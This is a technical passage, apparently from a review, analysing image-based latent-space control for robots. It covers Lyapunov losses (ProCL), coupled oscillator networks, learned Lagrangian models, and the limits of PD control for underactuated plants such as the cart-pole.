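Suppose a unit mass on a frictionless track is at position 0.3 with velocity 0.2, and the random input is 0.5. With Kp = 10, Kd = 2 and a target velocity of zero, the pseudo-target is at 0.39. V falls from 0.0121 at the start of the step to 0.0114 after 0.05 seconds, so an encoder that returns the true position and velocity has zero loss.

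An encoder that reverses every sign places the mass at −0.3 with velocity −0.2, and the same input of 0.5 corresponds to a pseudo-target at −0.29. Because the motor is speeding the mass up, the encoded position moves away from this target. V rises from 0.0041 to 0.0055, and the loss is 0.028. The Lyapunov loss can therefore detect the reversed signs from a single transition, without needing the true position.

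With an input of −0.5 in the same state, V also falls for the mirrored encoder, so that transition would not reveal the mirroring. The loss can distinguish the two encoders only if the transitions cover a variety of inputs and velocities, which random inputs provide.

Each pseudo-target lasts for only one step because the next random input corresponds to a different target. The data therefore contain no complete trajectory of the plant approaching a single goal. Training tests whether V rises over one frame and relies on Lyapunov's argument for convergence over many frames.

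### Why training adds noise

An encoder that maps every image to the same latent state achieves a perfect Lyapunov loss, because V stays constant from step to step and its rate of change is zero.

The loss can even lead the encoder in that direction. Suppose the encoder returns the true position of the unit mass multiplied by a scale s. Write p for the mass's true velocity, and set the target velocity to zero. In continuous time, the rate of change of V is then

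dV/dt = −0.2 s p [ (1 − s) u + 2 s p ]

At s = 1 this is −0.4p², which is never positive, and at s = 0 it is zero. For s between 0 and 1, it is positive on some of the steps where the motor brakes the mass. If the encoder starts at an intermediate scale, training can therefore lower the loss either by increasing s towards the correct value of 1 or by reducing it to 0.

PC3's consistency loss has the same weakness, because prediction is easiest when all latent states lie close together. Shu and colleagues prevent this by adding Gaussian noise of fixed size to the encoded next state during training. No model can predict the next state more precisely than the noise allows, so shrinking the latent space soon stops improving the consistency loss. Shrinking also worsens the predictive-coding loss, because the noise makes states harder to tell apart when they are closer together.

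In experiments with PC3 on the simulated pendulum, removing the noise reduced the mean squared length of the latent states from 16.2 to 0.04. The share of time in the goal region fell from 99% to 65% for balancing and from 58% to zero for swing-up. Keeping the noise but removing the consistency loss raised the mean squared length to 102. The size of the noise thus sets a balance between the two losses, and the designer has to tune it.

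ProCL also relies on added noise to keep the latent space from shrinking. The latent scale matters more for a PD law than for a planner that uses its model each time it plans, because the PD gains are fixed. If the encoder halves its output, the law computes half the control input for the same physical error.

### The algorithm

Before training, the designer chooses Kp, Kd, Q and the noise level, and records images from the plant while it moves under random inputs. Training then repeats these steps:

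1. Draw a batch of transitions. Each contains three consecutive images, enough for two latent states, and the input applied between the last two images.
2. Encode each image separately and compute the velocities from the differences.
3. Use the recorded input to compute a pseudo-target for each transition.
4. Evaluate V before and after the step, and average max(0, rate) over the batch.
5. Add noise to the encoded next state and compute the losses taken over from PC3.
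6. Adjust the encoder and the latent dynamics model to reduce the weighted sum of all the losses.

### The chosen gains on a unit mass

The equations above are simple enough to work out what the loss rewards. The following calculations assume a frictionless unit mass, continuous time and, at first, an encoder that returns the true position and velocity. Write e = h − h* for the position error and w = v − v* for the velocity error, and let the target velocity be zero. With weights q₁ for position and q₂ for velocity,

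dV/dt = 2 (q₁ − q₂ Kp) e w − 2 q₂ Kd w²

With ProCL's values, q₁ = 1, q₂ = 0.1 and Kp = 10, the first bracket is zero. The cross term cancels, and with Kd = 2 the rest is

dV/dt = −0.4 v²

This is the first section's energy argument for the mass on a track, since 0.1 is 1/Kp. The correct encoder has zero loss in every state.

Now raise Kp to 20 and leave Q alone. The loop remains stable, as it does for any positive gains, but the rate becomes

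dV/dt = −2 e w − 0.4 w²

A mass one unit from the target and approaching it at speed 1 has e = 1 and w = −1, so V rises at a rate of 1.6. The mass is moving as the designer wants, but V rises because the stronger spring makes the mass gain speed quickly and Q weights speed too heavily. The loss is positive whenever the mass is approaching the target and its distance exceeds 0.2 seconds times its speed. These states cover about 44% of directions in the plane of e and w.

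The encoder can remove this penalty by changing its scale. If it returns s times the true position, each input accelerates the latent coordinate s times as much, and the cross term cancels when

s Kp = q₁ / q₂ = 10

With Kp = 20, the encoder would have to return half the true position. The loop then responds to position errors as strongly as it did with Kp = 10, but the effective damping falls from 2 to 1 and the damping ratio from 0.32 to 0.16. A designer who doubles Kp to get a stiffer controller may therefore get one that is no stiffer and oscillates for longer. Making the loop stiffer requires changing Q along with the gain.

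The same freedom also helps, because the encoder can compensate for a mass that the designer does not know. For a mass of two kilograms, for example, the cross term cancels at s = 2. NewtonianVAE learns the effect of the input as a coefficient in its latent model, but its PD law does not use that coefficient. ProCL's training favors an encoder that builds this effect into the coordinates on which the law acts. How far this happens in practice depends on the other losses, which also affect the scale.

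### Pseudo-targets with a velocity

If the pseudo-target also has a velocity v*, the PD law gives only one equation per coordinate for two unknowns, position and velocity, so another rule is needed to set v*. Zero is the natural choice when the robot must reach a goal and stop there, but v* is generally nonzero when it must follow a moving target.

The position h* stays fixed while the loss compares V before and after the step. The position error therefore changes at the rate v = w + v*, and for the unit mass with ProCL's gains and weights,

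dV/dt = 2 e v* − 0.4 w²

The first term can be positive even if the encoder is perfect. Suppose v* = 0.5 and the mass is 0.1 past the target position, moving at the target velocity. Then e = 0.1 and w = 0, and V rises at a rate of 0.1 even though the PD law is braking correctly, with an input of −1. The penalty arises because the target is inconsistent, with a nonzero velocity but a fixed position.

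The rule for choosing v* determines how often this happens. If v* equals the mass's current velocity, then w = 0, e = −u/10 and the rate is −0.2uv. The loss then penalises every step on which the motor brakes, which is half of all steps if the random inputs are independent of the direction of motion. Choosing the pseudo-target nearest to the current latent state in Euclidean distance gives almost the same result.

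Advancing the target position by v*Δt between the two evaluations of V fixes this. The position error then changes at the rate w, and dV/dt returns to −0.4w² in the limit of short time steps. If the target position stays fixed while v is nonzero, no correct encoder can bring the loss to zero. In that case, a positive loss at the end of training does not mean the encoder is bad, and the optimiser may distort good coordinates to reduce it.

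### What a low loss can certify

A stability certificate must hold for every state in a region, but the training loss is an average over sampled states. Chang and colleagues used their loss, the Lyapunov risk, only to find candidate functions, and also searched the whole region for violations. Chang and Gao had only samples, which they state cannot certify a true Lyapunov function.

Samples are especially sparse where the robot should stop. Suppose 10,000 recorded states are spread evenly over positions and velocities between −1 and 1. A disc of radius 0.01 around a goal at rest would contain, on average, fewer than one of them. An encoder with the wrong slope there could prevent the robot from ever settling, and the average loss would hardly change.

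The inputs also limit the coverage. If they range from −1 to 1 and Kp is 10, a plant at rest never has a pseudo-target more than 0.1 away. For a real goal at distance 1, the control law gives an input of 10, more than the motor can deliver. If a mass at that distance is moving away from the goal at speed 0.5, V falls at a rate of 0.1 with no limit on the input, but rises at a rate of 0.9 when the input is capped at −1. The capped loop still converges for this mass, but V no longer proves it, and the training data contain no such case.

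Some violations of the decrease condition do no harm. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) studies functions that fail to decrease in small parts of the state space. In the version that Chang and Gao use, V must fall at a rate greater than aV, for some positive a, everywhere between an inner and an outer level of V except in small patches. If every connected patch has a small enough volume, the plant passes through each one before V can rise much, so a trajectory that starts slightly inside the outer level ends up close to the inner one.

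This result does not readily apply to ProCL, because ProCL's loss only requires that V does not rise. An ideal unit mass has dV/dt = 0 whenever its velocity is zero, at any distance from the target. For a = 0.1, V falls too slowly in 30% of directions in the plane of e and w, and these states form wedges that reach from the inner level to the outer one. A smaller a makes the wedges thinner, but the patch size that the theorem allows also depends on a.

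The loss can also be zero when the plant does not converge. For example, V stays constant for the frictionless mass with Kd = 0 and for a joint that sticks short of its goal. LaSalle's theorem shows that the damped mass converges, but the training loss includes no such check on the actual plant.

Adding a margin would make the condition strict. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), whose controllers act on the physical state, uses the penalty

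max(0, V(next) − V + δ)

with a positive δ. This penalises a V that merely stays constant, so an encoder with the same output for every image would no longer have a perfect score. But a fixed δ cannot hold right next to the target, where V is already smaller than δ. A margin proportional to V avoids that problem.

ProCL would also need a different Q. With separate weights for position and velocity and no cross term, dV/dt is zero at w = 0 whatever the weights, so even the ideal mass would violate the margin. A small cross term is enough to fix this. For the same mass and gains,

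V = e² + 0.1 e w + 0.09 w²

gives

dV/dt = −e² − 0.26 w²

This V falls everywhere except at the target, at a rate of at least 0.9V.

Even if V strictly decreased everywhere, this would show only that the encoding of the plant's state approaches the encoding of the goal. If a wrong arm position has the same encoding as the goal, the arm could settle there with V at zero.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out what a Lyapunov function for a latent model implies for the plant. Their encoder receives the physical state, not images. They require V to fall at a rate of at least ρV in the latent loop, with ρ above zero. They also require a bound γ on the difference between the model's predicted motion and the encoded motion of the plant, at every state in a region. If V changes by at most L per unit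 of distance in the latent space, then along the plant's true motion

dV/dt ≤ −ρV + Lγ

V therefore decreases wherever it exceeds Lγ/ρ, so a trajectory that stays in the region approaches the set where V ≤ Lγ/ρ. ProCL's V has ρ = 0 for the ideal mass, so the bound is infinite. For the V with the cross term, ρ is 0.9, and L is about 2 within a distance of 1 from the target. With a model error of 0.01, the final position error is then guaranteed to be at most 0.15. This bound is very conservative, because a constant error of 0.01 in the acceleration would shift the mass by only 0.001.

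ProCL's own loss compares encodings of recorded images, so it does not include errors from the latent dynamics model. In this respect, the loss is closer to the deployed control loop than a proof about the latent model would be. But it does not give a bound that holds at every state or guarantee that the encoder distinguishes the goal from other states.

### Experiments

Wang and colleagues tested ProCL only in simulation, in three environments. They trained it on 10,000 or 50,000 steps of random motion and compared the controllers over 50 episodes. ProCL performed better than NewtonianVAE in two of the three environments.

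The controller gains are another possible reason for the improvement. As the previous section described, the NewtonianVAE models ran with their original gains, which give much less damping than ProCL's. Jaques and colleagues also used an integral gain of 2. If the comparison kept it, a frictionless unit mass would take 5.6 seconds to halve its oscillations, compared with 0.7 seconds under ProCL's gains, even if both encoders were perfect. Friction in the simulated plants would narrow this gap, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to credit the Lyapunov loss with the whole improvement.

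The training data also differed. Jaques and colleagues had used between 30,000 and 100,000 steps per system. It would be fairer to train both encoders on the same recordings and tune the gains separately for each.

PC3 failed under PD control. Shu and colleagues designed this kind of latent space for iterative LQR, and reported that with that controller it kept a simulated cart-pole in its goal region 96% of the time. They suggested trying other kinds of controller next. The failure under PD control is good evidence that accurate prediction and low curvature are not enough to make a latent space PD-controllable, and that training has to take the PD law into account in some way.

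ProCL also followed moving targets. The PD law receives the target's position and velocity at every step, but not its acceleration, so it lags on curved or uneven paths. For a unit mass with Kp = 10 and Kd = 2, the error is 11% of the swing when the target swings back and forth every 6.3 seconds, and 55% when it moves twice as fast. These errors occur even with a perfect encoder, and a lower Lyapunov loss would not remove them. The learned force that Jaques and colleagues added for tracing a letter can supply the missing acceleration.

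## Latent models that are stable by construction

ProCL's Lyapunov loss is one term in a sum, so training can end with a latent space in which V still rises. The alternative is to choose an equation for the latent dynamics that has a Lyapunov function for every value its parameters can take. The simplest such equation is a damped spring:

d²z/dt² = −k z − d · dz/dt

When k and d are positive, z returns to zero from any starting point. If the program trains the logarithms of k and d, both stay positive, so training can make the spring stiffer or softer but cannot make it unstable.

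A single spring can model very few robots. In *Input-to-State Stable Coupled Oscillator Networks* (NeurIPS 2024), Maximilian Stölzle and Cosimo Della Santina join several springs into a Coupled Oscillator Network (CON). Their encoder takes camera images, and they use the network to control a simulated soft robot, a flexible arm that bends along its whole length instead of at joints.

### Finding an energy

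Each latent coordinate in CON is the position of an oscillator. The positions x obey

d²x/dt² = g(u) − K x − D dx/dt − tanh(W x + b)

Here K is a matrix of stiffnesses (not the LQR gain), D is a matrix of damping coefficients, and g uses a small neural network to convert the motor input u into forces on the oscillators. The last term makes the springs nonlinear. It mixes the positions using the matrix W, adds the offset b, and applies tanh, which limits each result to between −1 and 1.

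In these coordinates the tanh force generally has no potential energy. A force has one only if moving the first coordinate changes the force on the second exactly as much as moving the second changes the force on the first, and W usually breaks that symmetry. Stölzle and Della Santina therefore change coordinates to z = W x, which requires W to be invertible. Each tanh then depends on one coordinate alone:

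M d²z/dt² + D dz/dt + K z + tanh(z + b) = g(u)

M is W⁻¹, and from here on D and K stand for the old matrices multiplied on the right by W⁻¹. Since tanh is the slope of log cosh, the potential energy is

U(z) = ½ zᵀK z + Σ log cosh(zᵢ + bᵢ)

and the kinetic energy is ½ wᵀM w, where w = dz/dt.

The stability theorems assume that M, D and K are positive definite. A matrix K is positive definite if it is symmetric and zᵀKz > 0 for every nonzero z. Physically, this means that every displacement produces a restoring force, every motion loses energy, and every acceleration requires force. The program enforces this with the Cholesky decomposition. It builds each matrix as RᵀR, where R is upper triangular with a positive diagonal, and trains the entries of R. It works with z from the start, so it never has to compute W.

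With K positive definite, U curves upwards in every direction. The unforced network therefore has exactly one rest position z̄, where K z̄ + tanh(z̄ + b) = 0.

### The Lyapunov function

The total energy falls at the rate wᵀD w, which is zero whenever the oscillators momentarily stop. This is the difficulty that the mass on a track presented, and LaSalle's theorem would resolve it here too. Stölzle and Della Santina instead add a small cross term, which makes the decrease strict. With e = z − z̄ for the displacement from rest, their function is

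V = ½ eᵀK e + ½ wᵀM w + μ eᵀM w + Σ [ log cosh(zᵢ + bᵢ) − log cosh(z̄ᵢ + bᵢ) − tanh(z̄ᵢ + bᵢ) eᵢ ]

Each bracket in the sum is the height of the log cosh curve above its tangent at the rest position, so it is never negative. Without any input,

dV/dt ≤ −[ μ eᵀK e + μ eᵀD w + wᵀ(D − μM) w ]

If μ is small enough, V is positive and the right-hand side is negative everywhere except at rest. V also grows without bound as the state moves away from rest. The rest state is therefore globally asymptotically stable, meaning that the unforced network returns to it from every starting state.

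For one oscillator of unit mass, μ is "small enough" if it is below both √k and d/(1 + d²/4k). With k = d = 1, any μ below 0.8 works. The paper's general formula for the second limit contains the smallest eigenvalue of M where it should contain the largest. The theorem still holds because some small μ always works, but calculating explicit constants requires the corrected formula.

The theorem holds for both random and trained network parameters, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good model of the robot from a bad one. That requires training data and losses that compare predicted images and latent states with recorded ones.

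### Input-to-state stability

A robot under control is never unforced, so Stölzle and Della Santina prove a second property. A system is input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting state dies out and a bounded input can push it only a bounded distance from rest. In symbols, with y = (e, w),

‖y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖y(0)‖, t) + γ( largest ‖g(u)‖ so far )

The function β is zero when the system starts at equilibrium, grows with the initial distance from it, and shrinks to zero over time. The function γ is zero when the force is zero and increases with the force. Without any force, only β remains, so the system is asymptotically stable.

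A system that converges without input can still diverge under a bounded input. For example, dx/dt = −x + xu converges to zero when u = 0 but grows exponentially under a constant input of 2. This cannot happen in CON because an input can add to dV/dt only in proportion to ‖y‖, while the damping and stiffness subtract an amount proportional to ‖y‖², so dV/dt is negative far enough from rest.

The explicit bound is loose. For one oscillator with unit mass, stiffness and damping, and b = 0, a constant force of 1 moves the rest position to 0.52, but no choice of the theorem's free constants brings γ(1) below about 7.5. The theorem must also cover the worst time-varying forces, but that explains only part of the gap. The theorem is useful in practice because it guarantees that long predictions stay bounded, however badly the network has learned the robot's dynamics.

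### From the energy to a controller

Holding a spring stretched takes a constant force, and the slope of U gives its size. The controller applies the force that holds the network at the target and adds feedback:

τ = K z_goal + tanh(z_goal + b) + Kp (z_goal − z) − Kd w + Ki ∫ tanh(υ(z_goal − z)) dt

The first two terms cancel the potential force at the target. The remaining terms form a PID law with a saturated integral. The tanh stops a large error from making the integral grow quickly, and υ sets how large an error must be before this limit takes effect. Engineers call the method potential shaping because the controller in effect replaces the potential energy with one whose minimum lies at the target.

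Without the integral, the new potential is

U(z) − U(z_goal) − ∇U(z_goal)ᵀ(z − z_goal) + ½ (z − z_goal)ᵀKp (z − z_goal)

The first three terms are the height of U above its tangent at the target, which is positive everywhere else because U curves upwards. The new total energy falls at the rate wᵀ(D + Kd)w, and LaSalle's theorem then gives convergence to the target from every latent state. This holds even with Kp = Kd = 0, because the network's own springs and dampers provide the restoring force and damping. With feedback but no cancelling force, the latent state settles short of the target. For example, with k = 1, b = 0, Kp = 1 and a target at 2, the single oscillator comes to rest at 0.70.

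The integral corrects the offset that remains when the learned potential is slightly wrong, but it can also destabilise the loop. The saturation limits how fast the integral grows, not how large it becomes, so the input-to-state theorem does not cover it. Near the target, one oscillator of mass m is stable only if

υ Ki < (d + Kd)(k + s + Kp) / m

where s, the slope of tanh at the target, lies between 0 and 1. Consider the gains that Stölzle and Della Santina chose for their soft robot, Kp = 0, Ki = 2, Kd = 0.05 and υ = 1. With m = k = d = 1 and b = 0, the limit is 2.1 for a target at 0 but 1.12 for a target at 2, so the loop would be stable at the first and unstable at the second. Their trained network presumably had more stiffness or damping, because the controller worked.

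The result τ is a force on imaginary oscillators, so a further network, the force decoder, converts it to a motor input, u = E(τ)τ. The decoder is trained to recover each recorded input from the force that g assigns to it. The soft-robot experiment used two latent coordinates and two inputs. With more coordinates than inputs, most latent forces would correspond to no input, and Stölzle and Della Santina did not investigate how much this would harm control.

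These arguments all concern the latent loop, but in the deployed loop z comes from an image, and neither theorem limits the encoder's error. If the encoder encodes the arm's shape with an offset that its encoding of the goal image does not share, the integral term brings the encoded error to zero and the arm stops in the wrong place. If the encoder misses a motion entirely, that motion cannot be detected from the latent energy. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* proves for linear plants that a controller given only latent states can succeed only if every such motion dies out by itself.

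The latent velocity is another source of error. Because differences between successive encodings were noisy, Stölzle and Della Santina used images to estimate the starting velocity of their predictions. They took the difference between the images before and after the current one and converted it into a latent velocity with the encoder's derivative. A running controller does not have the next image yet, so it must use a one-sided difference or accept a delay of one frame.

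### Results on soft robots

Stölzle and Della Santina first tested how well latent models predict images. They simulated soft robots with one, two and three segments, rendered them as greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, and trained several models on two-second sequences with constant random inputs. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error on unseen sequences, averaged over three training runs, for pixel values between −1 and 1. The coRNN is an earlier network of coupled oscillators without CON's energy structure, and the GRU is a standard recurrent network. The neural ODE is an ordinary neural network that computes the acceleration of the latent coordinates.

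| Latent model | One segment | Two segments | Three segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| coRNN | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| GRU | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.215 |
| Neural ODE for acceleration | 0.249 | 0.104 | 0.190 |
| CON, small | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.179 |
| CON, medium | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.179 |

The paper highlights that CON's prediction error was 60% lower than coRNN's on the two-segment robot. But coRNN was a weak baseline there, and the GRU predicted slightly better than CON. A fairer conclusion is that the stability constraint reduced accuracy only slightly on these robots. The small CON also used only 676 parameters for its two-segment dynamics, compared with 3,062 for the neural ODE.

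The control test was also simulated. The encoder received a rendered image of the two-segment robot 100 times per second, and the controller steered the robot through seven target shapes, each given as an image. The tracking error is a curvature error in radians per metre, and the targets had curvatures of up to about 16 radians per metre in each direction.

With PID feedback in latent space, the neural ODE had an error of 2.88 and CON had an error of 4.08. Adding the force that cancels the potential reduced CON's error to 2.12, 26% below the neural ODE's. The improvement therefore comes from the cancelling force rather than from the oscillator latent space as such. Better prediction does not explain it either, since CON's pixel error with two latent coordinates was 0.163, compared with 0.110 for the neural ODE.

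The researchers compared the models on one sequence of targets and tuned the gains separately for each model. For the neural ODE, they used the training run with the lowest validation loss, but for CON they used the run whose stiffness was most nearly equal in all directions, because they had found that control suffered when one direction was much stiffer than another. A designer who repeats the method should expect some training runs to give worse control than the published one.

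A simpler experiment, on a simulated mass on a spring, supports the idea more directly. A CON with a single oscillator learned a latent coordinate almost proportional to the true position. A controller that used only damping and the cancelling force, without position feedback, brought the mass to rest close to each target, which would not happen if the learned potential were badly wrong.

Oscillator models have since controlled a physical soft robot, but without feedback. *Learning Visually Interpretable Oscillator Networks for Soft Continuum Robots from Video* (2025) introduced a variant in which each oscillator corresponds to a visible place in the image, using a decoder that learns which parts of the image to attend to. In *Accurate Open-Loop Control of a Soft Continuum Robot*, Krauss, Licher and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a 15-minute recording of a two-segment pneumatic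 arm. They used the model to compute entire pressure sequences in advance, and the arm executed them without camera feedback for up to 20 seconds at a time.

The arm followed the targets closely, except in fast upward swings, where the pressure controller could not keep up. Excluding those swings, the mean squared pixel error with the new decoder was 0.0066 for the oscillator model and 0.0055 for a latent model with linear dynamics and no stability constraint. With an ordinary decoder, the oscillator model had the lower error, at 0.0096 against 0.0128. The choice of decoder therefore affected the error more than the stability guarantee did. The arm can run without feedback only because it settles on its own when the pressures stop changing.

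### Learned Lagrangian models

CON belongs to the wider family of Lagrangian models, which derive their equations of motion from a kinetic and a potential energy. Most of these models represent the energies with neural networks that are far less restricted than CON. *Unsupervised Learning of Lagrangian Dynamics from Images for Prediction and Control* (Zhong and Leonard, 2020) learned such a model from images four years before CON. Someone must supply its encoder with the number of moving parts, an image of each part separated from the rest, and the way the parts connect. With this information, the encoder produces latent coordinates that are recognisable positions and angles.

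The learned potential V(q) can have peaks as well as valleys, so the model can represent a pendulum that falls from the upright position. The control law cancels the potential force at the current position, not at the target as in CON, and puts a new spring in its place. If the input drives each coordinate directly, with unit strength, it is

u = ∂V/∂q − Kp (q − q_goal) − Kd dq/dt

For a pendulum at angle θ from upright, with mass m and length l, gravity exerts a torque of m g l sin θ away from upright. With a perfect model, the controller cancels all of this torque, and any positive Kp and Kd stabilise the upright position. If the learned potential is 10% too weak, a tenth of the torque remains and Kp must exceed 0.1 m g l, compared with m g l without cancellation.

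Zhong and Leonard brought a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and two-link arm to upright positions in this way, encoding a new image at every step. They gave no stability theorem for that loop. The control law also requires a motor for every coordinate, so they added motors that the standard cart-pole and two-link arm lack.

*Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics*, by Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026), provides theorems but does not use images. Its encoder compresses the measured configuration and velocity of a plant with many coordinates into a few. The exponential bound described in the first section holds only near the training data. It also assumes that the learned energies and damping are exact, that the encoder separates the retained motions cleanly from the discarded ones, and that every coordinate has its own actuator.

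Friedl and colleagues then drop the assumption of an exact model. They collect its errors into a disturbance Δ and prove that the latent tracking error obeys

‖x(t)‖ ≤ c e^(−λt) ‖x(0)‖ + γ · (largest ‖Δ‖)

This is input-to-state stability again, with the model's error as the input. The state converges exponentially to a tube around the reference, and the tube is wider when the model's error is larger. The errors must also be small enough for the tube to fit inside the region where the bounds apply.

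Part of Δ comes from the encoder. When it compresses a velocity, it keeps one component and discards another. Unless the two are perpendicular with respect to the plant's mass matrix, forces on the discarded motions also affect the retained ones. Friedl and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the same kind of bound holds for the complete plant, including the discarded motions. They argue that in soft and deformable objects these motions usually settle by themselves.

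On a simulated pendulum with 15 coordinates, compressed to three, their controller tracked circular paths much more accurately than a PD law. The small oscillations that the encoder discarded remained, but adding PD feedback on the full measured state reduced them. They also had a humanoid robot move a plush monkey to chosen poses, using a separate vision system that first turned camera images into the positions and velocities of 351 points. The theorem does not cover this experiment because there were only three inputs for all these points.

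López-Broceño, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Dynamics of Deformable Linear Objects Through Coupled Oscillators*, again use oscillators, here to model a cable that two robot arms hold at its ends. The model receives the positions of markers along the cable and converts them to latent coordinates with an invertible affine map, which loses no information, instead of a compressing encoder. Stability in the latent coordinates therefore implies stability in the marker positions, an inference that no image encoder has allowed so far. The same map also converts forces, under the condition that a force does the same work in both sets of coordinates, so the method needs no separately trained force decoder.

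The holding force plus PD feedback at the two ends provably brings the modelled cable from any starting state to any target shape that end forces can support. This guarantee applies to the physical cable only if its dynamics match the model everywhere. Compared with PD control alone, the controller reduced the average error at the ends by at least 97.5% on simulated cables, but by 27.9% on a heavy electrical cable held by a real robot, which suggests how much that condition matters.

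Their simulations also show the benefit of restricting the energies. A general Lagrangian neural network predicted about as well as the oscillator model over the one-second horizon used in training, but diverged beyond it. Lagrangian structure guarantees stability when the matrices are positive definite and the potential curves upwards, but López-Broceño and colleagues note that the structure alone is not enough.

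### A pole balanced upright

The same restriction makes CON the wrong model for some robots. Under any constant input, a CON has one rest position, which attracts every other state. A one-metre pole standing on end, with its mass at the tip, falls away from upright. If it is released at rest one degree from vertical, it leans more than 11 degrees a second later. A CON with its rest position at upright predicts that the pole will return to upright. More training cannot fix this, because an open-loop stable latent model cannot match an unstable plant, as a later section explains.

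The error would carry over to the controller. The best soft-robot controller had Kp = 0 and relied on the arm's own stiffness to pull it towards the target. But gravity acts on an upright pole as a spring with negative stiffness, so with Kp = 0, no choice of damping and integral gain can stabilise the pole.

Stölzle and Della Santina acknowledge that pendulums and robot arms under gravity have several equilibria, and recommend CON for these systems only near a stable one. To represent several equilibria, they suggest returning to the original coordinates x and letting W be negative definite. For a single oscillator with k = 1, W = −2 and b = 0, this makes the position x = 0 unstable and creates two attracting positions at about ±0.96, like a pole that can fall to a stop on either side. But M = W⁻¹ is now negative, so neither theorem applies, and the feedback has to provide the stability that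 the model no longer has.

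## Physical systems that PD control cannot handle

NewtonianVAE and ProCL, like CON, cannot balance a pole, though for a different reason. Jaques and colleagues assume a plant that proportional control can steer, and Wang and colleagues assume one that PD control can steer. An encoder can supply better coordinates, but it cannot add a motor or speed up the camera. The assumption combines several requirements, each of which some common machines violate.

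### Fewer motors than coordinates

A physical system is fully actuated if it has as many independent inputs as coordinates, and underactuated if it has fewer. A cart-pole has two coordinates, the cart's position p and the pole's angle θ from upright, but only one input, which pushes the cart. NewtonianVAE and ProCL both pair each input with one latent coordinate, so for a cart-pole they would control a single latent coordinate h.

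To see whether this could work, suppose that the motor sets the cart's acceleration a, and that the pole is a light rod of length l with a weight at its tip. Near upright,

d²p/dt² = a

l · d²θ/dt² = g θ − a

where θ is positive when the pole leans towards larger p. Linear feedback on all four states has the form

a = k₁ p + k₂ dp/dt + k₃ θ + k₄ dθ/dt

For a one-metre pole and a target at p = 0, the gains 1.63, 3.26, 35.4 and 11.3 balance the pole and bring the cart to the target. The gain on the cart's position is positive, whereas a PD law would make it negative. If the cart is to the right of its target, it must first accelerate further right so that the pole tips left, then drive left to stay under the pole. A separate PD law for the cart would push it left immediately and tip the pole right.

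A PD law on a mixture h = αp + βθ does not work either. Deviations in the loop grow or shrink as e^(st), where s solves

l s⁴ + (k₄ − l k₂) s³ + (k₃ − l k₁ − g) s² + g k₂ s + g k₁ = 0

Under the PD law, k₁/k₃ and k₂/k₄ both equal α/β. The Routh–Hurwitz stability criterion then reduces to −g > 0, which no choice of gains can satisfy. A nonlinear encoder does not help, because any smooth h is approximately linear close to the target.

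A designer could instead use a gain matrix with one row and two columns, which recovers the four-state law. But choosing its entries, including their signs, requires a model of how the cart and pole affect each other. Similarly, Tedrake (2009) notes that a controller for the acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow, must exploit the coupling between the two joints. With a one-by-two gain matrix, ProCL would also lose its unique pseudo-target, because computing the target's position requires inverting Kp, and only a square matrix has an inverse.

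Compressing a robot's state into a few latent coordinates can cause a similar problem even when every joint has a motor. *Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics* calls this virtual underactuation. For example, forces computed from three latent coordinates can push a 15-joint pendulum in only three independent directions at any moment. The encoder in this paper receives measured positions and velocities rather than camera images.

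### Balancing a real pole from images

Linear feedback on all four states also works when the controller sees only images. Lee, Schoedel and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback*, balanced a real cart-pole this way, without a neural network. Their controller keeps an estimate x̂ of the four states and updates it with each new image:

x̂(t+1) = M x̂(t) + N u(t) + L y(t+1) + d

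Here y is the list of all pixel values, and each row of L contains one weight per pixel. The control law is u = −K x̂. The estimator predicts the state and then corrects the prediction using a measurement, a design called a Luenberger observer. It estimates velocities from earlier images and inputs, so it does not need to subtract consecutive encodings.

The controller needs only images when it runs, but training also requires the measured state. A conventional "teacher" controller first balances the pole using position sensors while a camera films it. Least-squares regression then finds the matrices M, N and L and the offset d that best reproduce the teacher's state estimates, while the gain K comes from the teacher.

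In simulation, Lee and colleagues tested the controller from 100 starting states drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations. It succeeded in 97% of trials after training on 40 demonstrations and in 100% after training on 80. A trial succeeded if it ended with the cart within 17.6 cm of the target and the pole within two degrees of upright. The images were 125 by 160 pixels, and the model used to design the teacher had parameter errors of up to 5%.

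The hardware controller learned from 50 seconds of data, made up of 20 demonstrations of 2.5 seconds each. Solving the regression took about four and a half minutes. The controller ran at 60 Hz on images of 115 by 140 pixels, and kept the pole up after pushes and while objects blocked part of the camera's view. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of L, which gives most pixels little weight, so that covering them has little effect. They show these recoveries but give no success rate for the hardware. The white pole stood out against a black background, and they expect the method to be sensitive to the camera's position. They showed the controller swinging the pole up only in simulation, where it required 76 nonlinear features of the state.

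They also propose a constraint on the regression that is meant to stop the estimation error from diverging, but it does not guarantee this. If A and B describe the plant and C maps its state to an image, the constraint keeps the matrix (I − LC)(A − BK) small, but the estimation error evolves with (I − LC)A. For a plant with one state that grows by 20% per step (A = 1.2) and BK = 1, setting L to zero satisfies the constraint, because (I − LC)(A − BK) = 0.2. The controller then ignores the camera, and its estimation error grows by 20% per step. A regression on good recordings is unlikely to choose such an L, but the constraint does not rule it out, so the evidence for stability comes from the trials.

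### Joints that turn all the way round

A joint that can turn through a full circle has one motor and one coordinate, but an encoder that maps its angle continuously to a single number cannot give every position a different number. Call the encoder's output at angle θ h(θ). The difference h(θ) − h(θ + 180°) changes sign when the joint makes half a turn, so it must be zero at some angle during that turn. At that angle, two opposite positions of the arm have the same latent coordinate.

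Training can confine the fault to a narrow range of angles, where h changes rapidly from one end of its scale to the other. If h falls from 3.14 to −3.14 between two frames 0.05 seconds apart, the computed velocity is −126 radians per second, and a derivative gain of 2 turns that into a command of about 250. The law can also turn the arm the long way round. If the arm is at 170 degrees and the goal is at −170, they are 20 degrees apart, but the law turns the arm 340 degrees in the other direction. Jaques et al. and Wang et al. avoided this by limiting Reacher's base joint to 160 degrees either way.

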